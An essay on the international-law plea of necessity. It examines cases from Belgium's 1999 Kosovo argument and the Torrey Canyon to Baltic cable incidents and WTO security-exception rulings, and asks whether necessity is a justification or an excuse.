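Belgium openly pleaded necessity in 1999. NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia since 24 March over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, and Yugoslavia asked the ICJ to order Belgium and nine other NATO states to stop. At the hearing on 10 May, Belgium's counsel, Rusen Ergec, argued primarily that the bombing was lawful (International Court of Justice, 1999). He said it rested on Security Council resolutions and did not breach the Charter because NATO was not attacking Yugoslavia's territorial integrity or political independence.

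Ergec pleaded necessity as a fallback, in case Belgium was found to have broken the ban on force. He defined necessity as a reason for violating a rule to protect, against a grave and imminent peril, "values which are higher" than those the rule protects. The peril was the "impending humanitarian catastrophe" that the Security Council had recognised in 1998. The higher values were the security of the region and rights that he considered peremptory, including the right to life and freedom from torture. He said the bombing was proportionate because it was aimed only at Yugoslavia's military and the industry supporting it.

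Ergec said that draft Article 33 reflected the principle, but his definition left out several of the article's conditions. It did not require the bombing to be the only way to prevent the catastrophe. It also replaced an essential interest of the invoking state with "values", which suited Belgium because the people in danger were not Belgians. Most seriously, the draft article barred the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, so Ergec's argument required an exception for a state protecting other peremptory norms.

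The International Law Commission has since rejected such an exception. In addition to its commentary to conclusion 18, it says in conclusion 19 that states must cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms "through lawful means". It explains that one state's breach of such a norm does not justify another state's breach of other rules.

Yugoslavia's counsel had argued in their opening speeches that NATO's action did not meet the conditions for necessity. Two days later, according to the transcript from the International Court of Justice (1999), Ergec complained that Yugoslavia's counsel Ian Brownlie had said "not one word" in reply to Belgium's version of the plea. In June the court voted twelve to four against ordering Belgium to stop the bombing. It never ruled on necessity, because the case ended without a decision on the merits.

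Manton reports that Belgium's NATO allies did not adopt its necessity argument, and that states outside NATO widely condemned the bombing as a breach of the ban on force. The Security Council had voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing, but a government could oppose that draft without accepting Belgium's legal argument, so the vote is weak evidence that states thought necessity could excuse force.

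## Acting alone to protect the sea: oil, fish and cables

Necessity probably cannot excuse armed force against another state, but governments have used milder coercion at sea against foreign ships that threatened a coast, a fishery or an undersea cable. On the high seas, generally only the state that registered a ship, its flag state, has authority over it. So a coastal state that seizes or destroys a foreign ship there usually breaches the flag state's rights, even if no other state is close enough to prevent the harm.

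### Russia's ban on sealing

To save the fur seals from extermination, Russia banned sealing by decree in a part of the high seas that no state controlled and no international rules governed. According to the International Law Commission, the Russian foreign minister explained the ban to the British ambassador in a letter of 24 February 1893. He pleaded the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures", called the ban "essentially precautionary" and said that Russia was willing to agree longer-term rules on sealing with Britain.

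The offer to negotiate strengthens Russia's case under Article 25. A ban that lasts only until the states agree on rules goes no further than the emergency requires, and Russia could argue that talks would not have finished before the hunting season opened. But Russia had already imposed the ban when it made the offer, so Britain would have had to negotiate while the hunting ground was closed. If Russia could have secured temporary limits in time by approaching Britain earlier, the ban was not the only way to save the seals.

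### The Torrey Canyon

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto submerged rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. It spilled large amounts of oil, which threatened the English coast. After several remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil still on board. The government gave no legal justification. It said only that the danger was extreme and that it had tried every other means first, and no state protested.

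The ILC counts the incident as support for the plea of necessity. In 1980 it wrote that the bombing would have been lawful even if the shipowner had not abandoned the wreck and had tried to prevent its destruction. But neither Britain nor Liberia had said what it believed the law to be, and Liberia may have kept quiet only because an abandoned wreck was not worth a dispute. The incident shows that states will tolerate such a measure in an emergency, but not whether they regard it as a breach that necessity excuses.

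States then adopted a convention in 1969 to govern intervention on the high seas in cases of oil pollution casualties. It allows a coastal state to act after a shipping accident if oil poses a "grave and imminent danger" to its coast and major harm is reasonably likely. The state must first consult the flag state, except in extreme urgency, and its measures must be proportionate to the damage. If it does more than is reasonably necessary, it must pay compensation for the excess.

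If both states are parties to the convention, a government in Britain's position no longer needs the plea as long as it meets these conditions. The convention also doesn't require the measure to be the only way to avert the danger. This looser test is fair because the flag states accepted it in advance, whereas a state facing a plea of necessity usually hasn't agreed to any such test.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves this right in Article 221 and does not limit it to oil. *Submarine Cables and Pipelines under International Law* (2024), an interim report by a committee of the International Law Association, a private society of international lawyers, discusses the article. Article 221 sets a high threshold. When Russia tried to justify seizing the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise, the arbitrators noted that Russia could not rely on the article because nobody could reasonably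 have expected major harm from the ship.

### The Estai

Some fish stocks on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, straddle the line between Canada's fishing zone and the high seas. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), a treaty body to which Canada belongs, sets conservation rules for the high-seas part. Canada thought these rules were ineffective, partly because a member could escape a quota by formally objecting to it. In 1994 Canada passed a law declaring that the stocks were "threatened with extinction" and allowing its officials to take urgent action to protect them.

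In March 1995 Canadian officials boarded and seized a Spanish trawler, the Estai, on the high seas. Canada said the arrest was necessary to stop Spanish boats from overfishing Greenland halibut. Spain replied that concern for conservation could not justify the arrest, because it violated the NAFO treaty. The European Community protested that the arrest could not be justified "by any means".

Spain took Canada to the ICJ, but in 1998 the court held that it could not hear the case because in May 1994 Canada had excluded disputes over such conservation measures from the court's jurisdiction. The two sides had already settled in April 1995, each keeping its own view of the law. Canada had agreed to release the ship and to repeal the regulations that applied its new law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels in the NAFO area.

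Later in 1995 states adopted a UN agreement on fish stocks that straddle national zones or migrate long distances. It lets inspectors from one party board another party's fishing boats on the high seas, in areas that a regional fisheries body manages. The flag state keeps the first right to investigate and punish a serious violation. Under the agreement, Canadian inspectors could check a Spanish trawler's catch without pleading necessity, but they would have to give Spain a chance to act before taking the ship to port.

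### Both cases under Article 25

Neither Britain nor Canada had to defend its action before a tribunal that could apply the conditions for necessity. The table shows how each would probably have fared.

| Requirement | Torrey Canyon | Estai |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Met, because oil threatened the ecology of the coast | Probably met, because the survival of the stocks was at stake |
| Grave and imminent peril | Met, because the oil was already spreading | Uncertain, because no tribunal tested Canada's evidence |
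| Only way | Probably met, because other remedies had failed | Doubtful, because NAFO and direct talks remained available |
| No serious impairment of others' essential interests | Met, because Liberia lost only a wreck | Probably met, because Spain temporarily lost the use of one trawler |
| Obligation does not exclude the plea | Probably met, because no treaty yet covered such accidents | Disputed, because the NAFO treaty dealt with overfishing |
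| No substantial contribution | Met, because Britain did not cause the wreck | Uncertain, because Canadian boats had also fished the Grand Banks |

Britain's case is strong on every point, although it depends on the government's own account of the remedies it tried.

Canada would first have difficulty proving the peril, since one trawler's catch could hardly decide whether a fish species survived in those waters. Canada's best answer is that a tribunal should judge the whole enforcement scheme, because an arrest that deterred an entire fleet might save the stock. Canada would then have to show that the whole scheme was necessary.

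On one reading, Spain's objection is that the NAFO treaty excludes the plea of necessity because states made the treaty to deal with overfishing. That argument is too broad. The Danube treaty also dealt with water quality and nature, yet the ICJ still tested Hungary's plea against the other conditions. A treaty for the ordinary management of a fishery does not obviously cover the imminent extinction of its fish.

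The objection works better as an argument that Canada had other means, since NAFO is the kind of fisheries agency that the ILC expects a state to use. Canada could reply that it had tried NAFO without success. But the two sides reached a settlement about six weeks after the arrest, which suggests that negotiation was still possible. Canada might say that only the arrest made the Europeans negotiate seriously, but necessity excuses only an act that itself averts the peril. An arrest meant to pressure Spain would have to qualify as a countermeasure instead.

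### Damaged cables and pipelines in the Baltic

Since 2023 Baltic governments have faced a similar choice over ships suspected of damaging seabed cables and pipelines. *Threats to critical maritime infrastructure in the Baltic Sea region* (Jacobsson, 2025) lists a dozen incidents between September 2022 and May 2025, not all of which involved damage. Governments responded differently to these five.

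| Date | Ship and flag | Suspected damage | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | NewNew Polar Bear, Hong Kong | A gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and data cables | Finland decided it had no right to board the ship outside its territorial waters |
| November 2024 | Yi Peng 3, China | Two data cables | Danish warships accompanied the ship, and coastal states asked China to consent to an inspection |
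| December 2024 | Eagle S, Cook Islands | A power cable and four data cables | Finland invited the tanker into its territorial waters, seized it and prosecuted three of its officers |
| January 2025 | Vezhen, Malta | A cable between Sweden and Latvia | Swedish authorities boarded the ship |
| May 2025 | Jaguar, suspected of having no valid flag | None, but the ship was approaching a power cable | Estonia ordered the tanker into its waters and, when it did not comply, escorted it away |

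According to Articles of War's *The Baltic Sea Cable-Cuts and Ship Interdiction* (2024), Finland's defence minister said after the November 2024 incident that the earlier reading of the law had been too cautious. But his Estonian counterpart still thought that checking a foreign ship in international waters was essentially impossible.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that NATO launched a naval operation, Baltic Sentry, in January 2025 to deter further damage. The same month, a Finnish court refused to release the Eagle S, according to Kauranen and Adomaitis (2025) in *Subsea Sabotage in the Baltic Sea*.

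Sabotage has been hard to prove. Swedish investigators could not establish whether the crew of the Yi Peng 3 had dropped its anchor deliberately. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against the officers of the Eagle S. The court found that the anchor fell because the mechanism securing it failed, and that prosecutors had not alleged deliberate damage. It treated the event as an "incident of navigation", for which only the flag state or the officers' home states could prosecute them. An appeal was pending in June 2026.

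### Could necessity justify boarding a ship?

A coastal state has wide powers over foreign ships in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Further out, in its exclusive economic zone, foreign ships have freedom of navigation. The coastal state may act there against pollution from a ruptured pipeline, but cutting a cable causes little or no pollution, so the law that followed the Torrey Canyon does little to protect cables.

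Other legal grounds are also narrow. An 1884 treaty lets warships check the papers of a ship suspected of breaking a telegraph cable, but it has only 39 parties, does not cover power cables and applies only after the damage is done. Some scholars would treat cable-cutting as piracy, which would allow any state's warships to seize the ship. The British government rejected that idea in December 2025, partly because other states could use such a novel reading of the law against Britain.

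In 2024 the International Law Association thought it "not unreasonable" to argue that the freedom to lay cables includes a right to protect them. Its committee had abandoned that argument by June 2026, when it completed its final report, *Submarine Cables and Pipelines under International Law* (2026). The report finds too little state practice to support such a right. It concludes that a coastal state may board a foreign ship to protect a cable in its economic zone only with the flag state's prior consent. Boarding without consent is a breach, which necessity may excuse in exceptional cases.

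The 2026 report accepts that energy and telecommunications can be essential interests. Its example of a grave and imminent peril is a threat to a cable or pipeline on which a state depends almost entirely. Tonga depended on a single international cable when a volcanic eruption damaged it in January 2022. Repairs took weeks, and the blackout disrupted flights, banks, schools and health services. If a ship were dragging its anchor towards such a cable and ignored every radio call, Tonga would have a strong case for boarding the ship. A country with eight data cables could usually send its traffic through the other seven if one failed, so a threat to one cable would seldom be grave.

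The report does not mention the contribution bar, which could matter here. Relying on a single cable makes the peril grave, but the flag state could reply that the government should have laid a second one. That argument would be fairer against a rich state that had ignored years of warnings than against a small island that could not afford another cable, where it would be harsh.

### The Eagle S as a test

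In *Unconventional Legal Approaches to Protecting Underwater Infrastructure*, a paper for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Lott (2025) says only briefly that states may consider relying on necessity. The paper does not apply the conditions for necessity one by one, but its account of the Eagle S helps in doing so. Lott thinks the tanker would probably have cut the one remaining power cable between Finland and the Baltic states if Finland had not stopped it. Those states were due to connect to the continental European grid less than two months later.

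A ship that has cut one cable and is dragging its anchor towards another clearly poses an imminent peril, but in the case of the Eagle S it is less clear whose essential interest was in danger. The cable it cut carried power mostly from Finland to Estonia, where electricity prices rose by about a tenth that winter and spring. The Helsinki court found that the effect on Finland's energy supply was not serious enough for the main charge. Estonia therefore had the stronger interest, but Finland stopped the ship. The ILC's commentary on Article 25 does not clearly let one state plead another's essential interest.

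The International Law Association would partly solve this problem by letting states that export energy through a cable plead necessity, as well as those that import it. Finland could then rely on its own interest as an exporter, but losing sales is usually less serious than losing power. The problem would not arise if Estonia joined the boarding and pleaded its own interest.

Finland would also have had trouble showing that boarding the tanker Eagle S outside Finnish territorial waters was the only way to protect the cables. It persuaded the crew to enter those waters, where it could seize the ship without relying on necessity. Such a request may fail, as Estonia's did with the Jaguar. If a crew refuses to raise the anchor and the flag state does not reply before the ship reaches the next cable, boarding may be the only way left to protect that cable.

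Necessity has an advantage over most other grounds for boarding a ship because the government need not prove sabotage, which investigators have struggled to do even months after an incident. The government must instead show that the ship is about to cause grave harm, and an anchor can cut a cable whether the crew lowered it deliberately or it came loose by accident.

### Boarding after the damage

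In 2024 Lott suggested in Articles of War that necessity might support enforcement against ships like the Yi Peng 3, which was already leaving the Baltic when Danish warships accompanied it. The International Law Association rejects necessity as a basis for boarding, arrest or prosecution once the grave and imminent peril has passed. The Association's view fits Article 25 better, since collecting evidence or punishing a crew cannot protect a cable that is already broken.

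Lott worries that saboteurs will exploit a gap in the law if governments never test it. An arrest might deter the next attack, but a general fear of future sabotage is not an imminent peril. Prevention can still be hard to distinguish from response at sea. If a ship has cut one cable and is heading for another with its anchor down, boarding it is prevention. Once the ship has raised its anchor and is sailing home, the state needs a legal basis other than necessity, such as consent, to board it.

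Officers who board a ship must avoid force as far as possible. The International Law Association warned in 2024 that coercion at sea can sometimes count as a prohibited use of force, and the boarding state would then face the arguments against pleading necessity for armed force. A coastguard crew that boards to secure a dragging anchor is in a much safer legal position than a warship that fires on a tanker.

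The legal scholar Robert Beckman has called for a treaty to protect submarine cables wherever the damage occurs and whatever the ship's flag. Lott doubts that states will agree on one soon. The treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, so a coastal state might still need to plead necessity if the suspect ship flew the flag of a state that had not joined.

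## Who decides whether the emergency is real

A coastguard that boards a ship to save a cable must decide quickly whether the danger is real, and a court can review that decision only later, if at all. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dam case, the ICJ held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. The court did not say how much weight judges should give the state's own view, or who decides when no court can hear the case.

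### Judging first and judging last

The state invoking necessity has to judge first, because an imminent peril leaves no time for a ruling. Whether anyone reviews its judgment depends on consent. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted it for disputes in general, many with reservations like the one that prevented a ruling on the Estai.

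Hungary's plea reached the International Court of Justice only because Hungary and Slovakia agreed in April 1993 to send it there, nearly four years after Hungary stopped work. The court ruled in September 1997. The two governments had also promised not to ask the court for interim orders during the case, and to consult each other and outside experts instead. Slovakia complained that Hungary should have used the 1977 treaty's own procedure for settling disputes before suspending anything.

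If no court has jurisdiction, the affected state can reject the plea and take countermeasures, but it may be wrong too. Each government then judges its own case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia both did this in their dispute over the Danube, and the court later found that both had acted unlawfully.

### Three ways to review a claim

Under full review, a tribunal decides for itself, on the evidence, whether the state met each condition. The ICJ took this approach in 1997. It received many scientific studies from both sides, spent four days visiting sites along the Danube, and found that Hungary had not established the peril.

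In a lighter review, a tribunal asks whether the government acted in good faith, that is, whether it honestly believed in the emergency and did not use it as a pretext. In a stricter review, the tribunal asks whether a reasonable government could have reached the same view.

The third arrangement is a self-judging clause, a treaty exception that appears to let the state relying on it decide whether its conditions are met. Some governments say a tribunal must then accept the state's decision, while others say the tribunal can still check whether the state made it in good faith.

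Suppose a treaty obliges a state to keep a tunnel open to its neighbour's lorries. The government closes the tunnel, saying the roof is about to fall in. The table shows whether a tribunal would accept that there was a peril.

| Standard | Sensors showed that the roof was failing | One engineer gave a mistaken warning, and ministers did not seek a second opinion | Ministers knew the tunnel was safe and wanted to hurt the neighbour's exporters |
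|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Yes | No, because better evidence was easy to obtain | No |
| Reasonableness | Yes | Probably not, because a reasonable government would have checked | No |
| Good faith | Yes | Yes | No, if the neighbour can prove what ministers knew |
| No review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When two competent engineers disagree, a tribunal using full review has to decide whose evidence is better, while a reasonableness test lets the government rely on either. Good-faith review is hard to apply in practice because ministers rarely write down that an emergency is a pretext. A tribunal usually has to infer the motive from how badly the measure fits the danger.

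### Article XI and the missing words

Article XI, the emergency clause in the investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, does not specify who decides whether a measure is necessary. Argentina argued that each state decides for itself. The *CMS*, *LG&E*, *Enron*, *Sempra* and *Continental Casualty* tribunals all disagreed, although they differed on whether the crisis justified Argentina's measures. The *CMS* tribunal reasoned that states say so expressly when they want the power to decide for themselves.

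The ICJ had reasoned similarly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It contrasted the security exception in a treaty between the two countries with the one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action that a state "considers necessary". The treaty with Nicaragua lacked the word "considers", and so does Article XI.

Later American practice supports this reading because it suggests that negotiators can exclude review explicitly when they want to. In a 2006 trade agreement with Peru, the United States included a footnote under which a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" whenever a state invokes the security clause in a dispute.

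The *LG&E* tribunal said that even under a self-judging clause it would still review Argentina's good faith, and that this would not differ much from the review it had carried out. That was probably true in *LG&E*, where the tribunal accepted Argentina's defence. But a review limited to good faith could have changed the result in *CMS* or *Enron*, since those tribunals rejected the plea without finding that Argentina had invented its crisis.

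### Djibouti v. France

In 2008 the ICJ applied a treaty clause that did contain such words. Djibouti had asked France in 2004 for its investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge working in Djibouti who was found dead there in 1995. It made the request under a 1986 treaty on help in criminal cases, which let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. France refused, and later agreed to let the court hear Djibouti's claim.

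France argued that the clause left the decision to France alone. The court accepted that the clause gave France very wide discretion, but held that France still had to use it in good faith and for one of the reasons listed in the treaty. The French investigating judge had explained internally that the file contained intelligence documents, and the court accepted this as a proper reason without reading the file.

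The court upheld the substance of France's secret security decision but still found a breach, because the treaty required a state to give reasons for a refusal and France gave none in its letter to Djibouti. Article 25 has no equivalent duty, so a state that pleads necessity cannot lose solely because it gave no reasons.

### The Russia transit ruling

The GATT's security exception, Article XXI(b), allows a WTO member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or come "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". No panel ruled on the exception until 2019.

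Ukraine had complained about limits on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia made the traffic enter from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and banned some goods. It argued that a panel could not review these measures once it had invoked the exception. The United States agreed that the matter was not for judges. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel*, Canada took the middle position that states may determine their own security interests but must do so in good faith.

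The WTO panel saw three ways to read "which it considers". The phrase could let a state decide only whether its action was necessary, or also what its essential interests were, or even whether there was a war or emergency. The panel rejected the widest reading, because the list of circumstances would not limit states if each could decide whether one of them existed. It treated the existence of an emergency as an objective fact, and held that ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.

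The panel also examined the drafting history. In 1947 the US War Department's representative proposed letting each member interpret the exception for itself, but the American delegation rejected the idea. An American delegate then told other governments that an exception for anything a member called security would "permit anything under the sun". The same delegate also said that a country at war must be able to determine its own security interests. The record therefore supports giving governments some leeway, but not an unlimited exception.

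The panel reviewed the other parts of the clause for good faith. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on the trade-law site IELP Blog, quotes the test. A state must describe its security interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. Its measures must also not be "implausible" as protection for that interest. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that Russia had met the test.

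The panel also said it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. Russia's position would have been different under Article 25, which bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the emergency.

*Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the ruling, argues that the panel asked for too little evidence, because the transit limits had obvious economic motives. This criticism of the plausibility test is fair, since a measure can pass even if security was only a minor reason for it. But the stricter test for the emergency itself would still stop a government from using the exception in an ordinary trade dispute, as it stopped the United States three years later.

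### American tariffs and the WTO panels

In December 2022 panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. According to Third World Network, they did not find that the United States had imposed the tariffs in time of war or other emergency, so the security exception did not justify them. The United States had insisted throughout that the exception was self-judging. IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) notes that the United States did not argue there was an actual emergency until its closing statements, and that the other side objected to the delay.

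Another panel ruled that month on an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. It held that the United States had not shown an emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022). The panel accepted that many governments were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but did not think the situation was grave enough, according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022).

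The United States rejected both sets of rulings. On the tariffs, its spokesman cited a "clear and unequivocal position, for over 70 years", according to AFP's *US rejects WTO verdict on its steel tariffs* (2022). That history is less clear in the 1947 records than he suggested. The United States also announced an appeal in the metals cases, which put them on hold indefinitely because the WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear it, according to the law-firm alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. A proposal to start filling the vacancies failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, with the United States opposed, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

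Two panel rulings in 2023 showed that a state's own label can have legal effects even when a tribunal has rejected its defence. China and Turkey had retaliated against American tariffs, arguing that they were really safeguards, which are emergency protections for domestic industry that other members may answer in kind. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) reports that the panel in Turkey's case held that the United States had sought to act under the security exception, so the rules on safeguards did not apply. Turkey's retaliation was therefore unlawful. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes the similar ruling against China as the first American win after four defeats on the tariffs.

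In March 2026 the United States proposed to end this kind of review. Under its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), each member would decide whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed, and a panel would only "note the invocation".

An American paper of December 2024 had also left the security judgment to the state, but it offered affected WTO members some redress. They could claim, without proving a breach, that a measure had upset the balance of trade benefits, and seek "rebalancing", as IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains. The American delegate had described something similar in 1947. The 2026 proposal on security does not mention rebalancing.

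An official quoted in Kanth's *WTO: US, EU, China clash over core rules* (2026) called the new proposal "seemingly dangerous" because it would justify any American action. Adopting it would take a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the WTO's 166 members. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the members' governing body made no concrete decisions on reform at its October 2026 meeting.

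### Notice, reasons and end dates

Other emergency regimes rely on judges but also require a government to announce what it is doing, so other states have something to check even if no court can hear the case.

| Regime | Notice and reasons | End of the measure | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | The state proclaims the emergency and immediately tells the other parties what it has suspended and why | The state must announce the end date | The UN Human Rights Committee, whose views are not binding |
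| Suspending rights under the European Convention on Human Rights | The state informs the Council of Europe of its measures and reasons | The state must report when the measures end | The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding |
| Import limits during a balance-of-payments crisis | The state notifies a WTO committee and consults other members | The state must ease the limits as its finances improve | The committee, with a statement from the IMF |
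| Countermeasures under the ILC's Articles | The state must ask the wrongdoer to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may first take urgent measures to preserve its rights | The state must stop once the wrongdoer has complied | Any court with jurisdiction |
| Necessity under Article 25 | None required | The state must resume performance after the emergency, but need not announce it | Any court with jurisdiction |

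The human rights treaties set no fixed time limit on an emergency, but the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on how long a state may detain people during one. In 1993 it accepted that Britain could hold terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland for up to seven days without bringing them before a judge. In 1996 it accepted that Turkey faced an emergency in its south-east but ruled that this did not justify holding a man for at least fourteen days without judicial supervision. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the court, found that Greece's military government had not shown that an emergency existed at all.

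The United States used the balance-of-payments procedure in 2026. According to WTO (2026), it notified the committee of a 10 per cent import surcharge, announced on 20 February, and at a meeting in May other members questioned whether the surcharge was necessary. The surcharge ended as planned on 24 July. The episode shows that a powerful state will sometimes explain an emergency measure to those it affects. It is weaker evidence of the committee's power, because an American statute set the end date and the committee completed its report only after the surcharge had ended.

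The comparison with countermeasures is awkward for the ILC because a state that has broken the law gets more procedural protection than a blameless one. A state must normally warn the lawbreaker and offer talks before taking countermeasures, but Article 25 requires neither step before breaching a blameless state's rights in an emergency. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also normally requires a state to give three months' notice before suspending or leaving a treaty because circumstances have changed.

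The ILC's 1996 draft included a part on settling disputes, which let either side start conciliation, but the ILC dropped that part in 2001. A duty to notify the affected state of the emergency would have been a smaller step. Notice need not delay the response, since the dam builders, for example, could message their neighbours while engineers were opening the floodgates. Requiring notice at the time would also expose a government that first described its emergency years later, in closing arguments.

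The "only way" test provides a partial check, because a state that never contacted its neighbour will struggle to prove that cooperation was impossible. But the neighbour can use that argument only if it can bring the dispute before a court.

### The case for deference and the case against

Governments often know more than judges about a threat, especially when the evidence comes from intelligence sources. Unlike arbitrators, they answer to the people they are protecting, and they may have only hours to make a decision that a tribunal can study for years. In the Hong Kong dispute, the Office of the US Trade Representative added that a trade body gains nothing by second-guessing states about what their security requires, because they are unlikely to agree on it. The United States also calls litigation futile, because no government would withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security.

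The case against deference is that a state could excuse any breach by claiming an emergency if nobody could test the claim. The WTO panel in the Russia case warned that an unreviewable exception would make a state's obligations depend on its own will. Other states would then have good reason to give less in return for its promises. If real and invented emergencies were both accepted without review, nobody could tell them apart, so governments with honest claims would lose credibility too.

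The need for speed is a good reason to let a state act first, but not to give it the final decision once the danger has passed. The state's better information is a reason to judge it on what it knew at the time, as the ILC already requires when assessing the peril. Democratic responsibility is an even weaker argument for leaving the decision to the state, because the people who suffer the consequences of a plea of necessity live in another country and cannot vote the government out.

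The futility argument is harder to answer, since the United States did keep its tariffs. But a ruling can still settle whether a breach occurred and what the injured state may do in response.

Secrecy is the best reason for courts to defer somewhat to governments, and Djibouti v. France suggests how far that deference should go. France withheld its file but explained what kind of material was in it. A court could accept such an explanation for details that only the government can know, while deciding for itself whether an emergency existed. If the government will not explain even this, the burden of proof should count against it.

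## Justification or excuse, and the duty to compensate

Even when a court accepts that an emergency was real, the affected state has suffered a loss it may have done nothing to deserve. Any duty it had to tolerate the breach, and any right it has to compensation, depend partly on whether necessity justifies the breach or only excuses it.

### What depends on the distinction

A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse shields the actor from the legal consequences of an act that stays wrongful, according to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law's *Justification and Excuse in International Law* (2018), a notice of a book by the legal scholar Federica Paddeu. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), James Crawford illustrates the difference with two killings. Killing in self-defence is lawful, whereas someone who kills in a fit of insanity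 may escape criminal responsibility although the killing is still unlawful.

The ILC's Articles do not specify whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. They list it among the "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", which is the language of justification, as Opinio Juris' *Emerging Voices* (2015) points out. But the ILC's commentary states that necessity cannot "excuse" the breach of a peremptory norm, and refers to a state whose earlier non-compliance "was excused".

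Suppose again that a city loses its water in an earthquake, and that its pumping from the neighbour's lake meets every condition of Article 25. If the pumping is justified, the neighbour has no right to stop it, but if it is only excused, it is still a wrong, and the neighbour may close the sluices on its own side of the border. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* makes the same distinction for prison guards, who may resist an escape that is merely excused but not one that is justified.

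A third state might lend the city pumps. Under the ILC's Articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is itself responsible. The lender would not be responsible if the pumping were justified, but if it were only excused, the lender would have assisted a wrong and would need its own defence. It may not have one, because its own people are not short of water. This is a good reason to treat necessity as a justification, because if the law lets a city save itself, it should not penalise those who help.

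The neighbour may also want payment for the water. A state normally owes reparation for a wrongful act and nothing for a lawful one. But two well-known cases from outside international law suggest that classifying necessity as an excuse or a justification does not settle whether compensation is due.

### The cabin and the dock

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, the philosopher Feinberg (1977) imagined a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard. The hiker breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified but had still infringed the owner's rights, and so owed compensation for the food, the window and the furniture.

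The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept it tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Two judges dissented, reasoning that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of such accidents.

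In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court held that a dock owner could be liable because his employee had cast off a family's boat in a storm. Under the two decisions, mooring in a storm is rightful, but the person who benefits must still pay for the damage.

The hiker's case resembles distress because a life is at stake. The steamship's case is closer to necessity because the crew deliberately protected one owner's property in a way that damaged another's. The Minnesota court added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and driven it against the dock. Crawford made a similar distinction in 1999, when he proposed compensation for distress and necessity but not for force majeure.

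Manton argues that a state that must pay can hardly have acted rightly, so necessity must be an excuse. Feinberg's hiker, who acted rightly but still owes money, is a counterexample. But neither the hiker's case nor the American dock case shows that states have a duty to compensate one another in such situations. An American court can develop a rule that prudent shipowners pay for the docks they damage, but an international tribunal has to find its rule in a treaty, custom or general principles of law.

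### Crawford, Lowe and Paddeu

Crawford leaned towards excuse. He told the International Law Commission (ILC) that a state acts from necessity because it has no better option, and that the situation should end as soon as possible. The obligation still matters during the emergency, because it represents what should have happened. He thought that force majeure, distress and necessity were more like "circumstances precluding responsibility", but he did not insist on separating them from the other three in the text, and the ILC kept one label for all six.

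Vaughan Lowe made the case for excuses in an article the same year. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Key debates* summarises his argument that an injured state's right to give up its own claim to reparation differs from a right to release another state from its duty to obey the law. A breach concerns the wider community even if the obligation is only between two states. In the lake example, the neighbour could decline to ask for money, but other states would still have an interest in calling the pumping a breach. This argument is stronger for a treaty that protects many states than for a water-sharing deal between two, where the neighbour could have made the pumping lawful by agreeing to it beforehand.

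Paddeu, in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, treats the plea as a justification because most states that support it classify it that way, and because states present it that way to courts and tribunals. The second reason is weaker, since a government defending against a claim would naturally rather say that it acted lawfully than that it did wrong but should be excused.

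Vidmar, in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, argues that international law should systematically separate justifications from excuses, and classifies necessity as an excuse. On this account, a justification is an exception that the law authorises, while an excuse covers a deliberate wrong that may have been the lesser evil. But the hiker's break-in was justified because it was the lesser evil, so this description does not settle whether necessity is a justification or an excuse.

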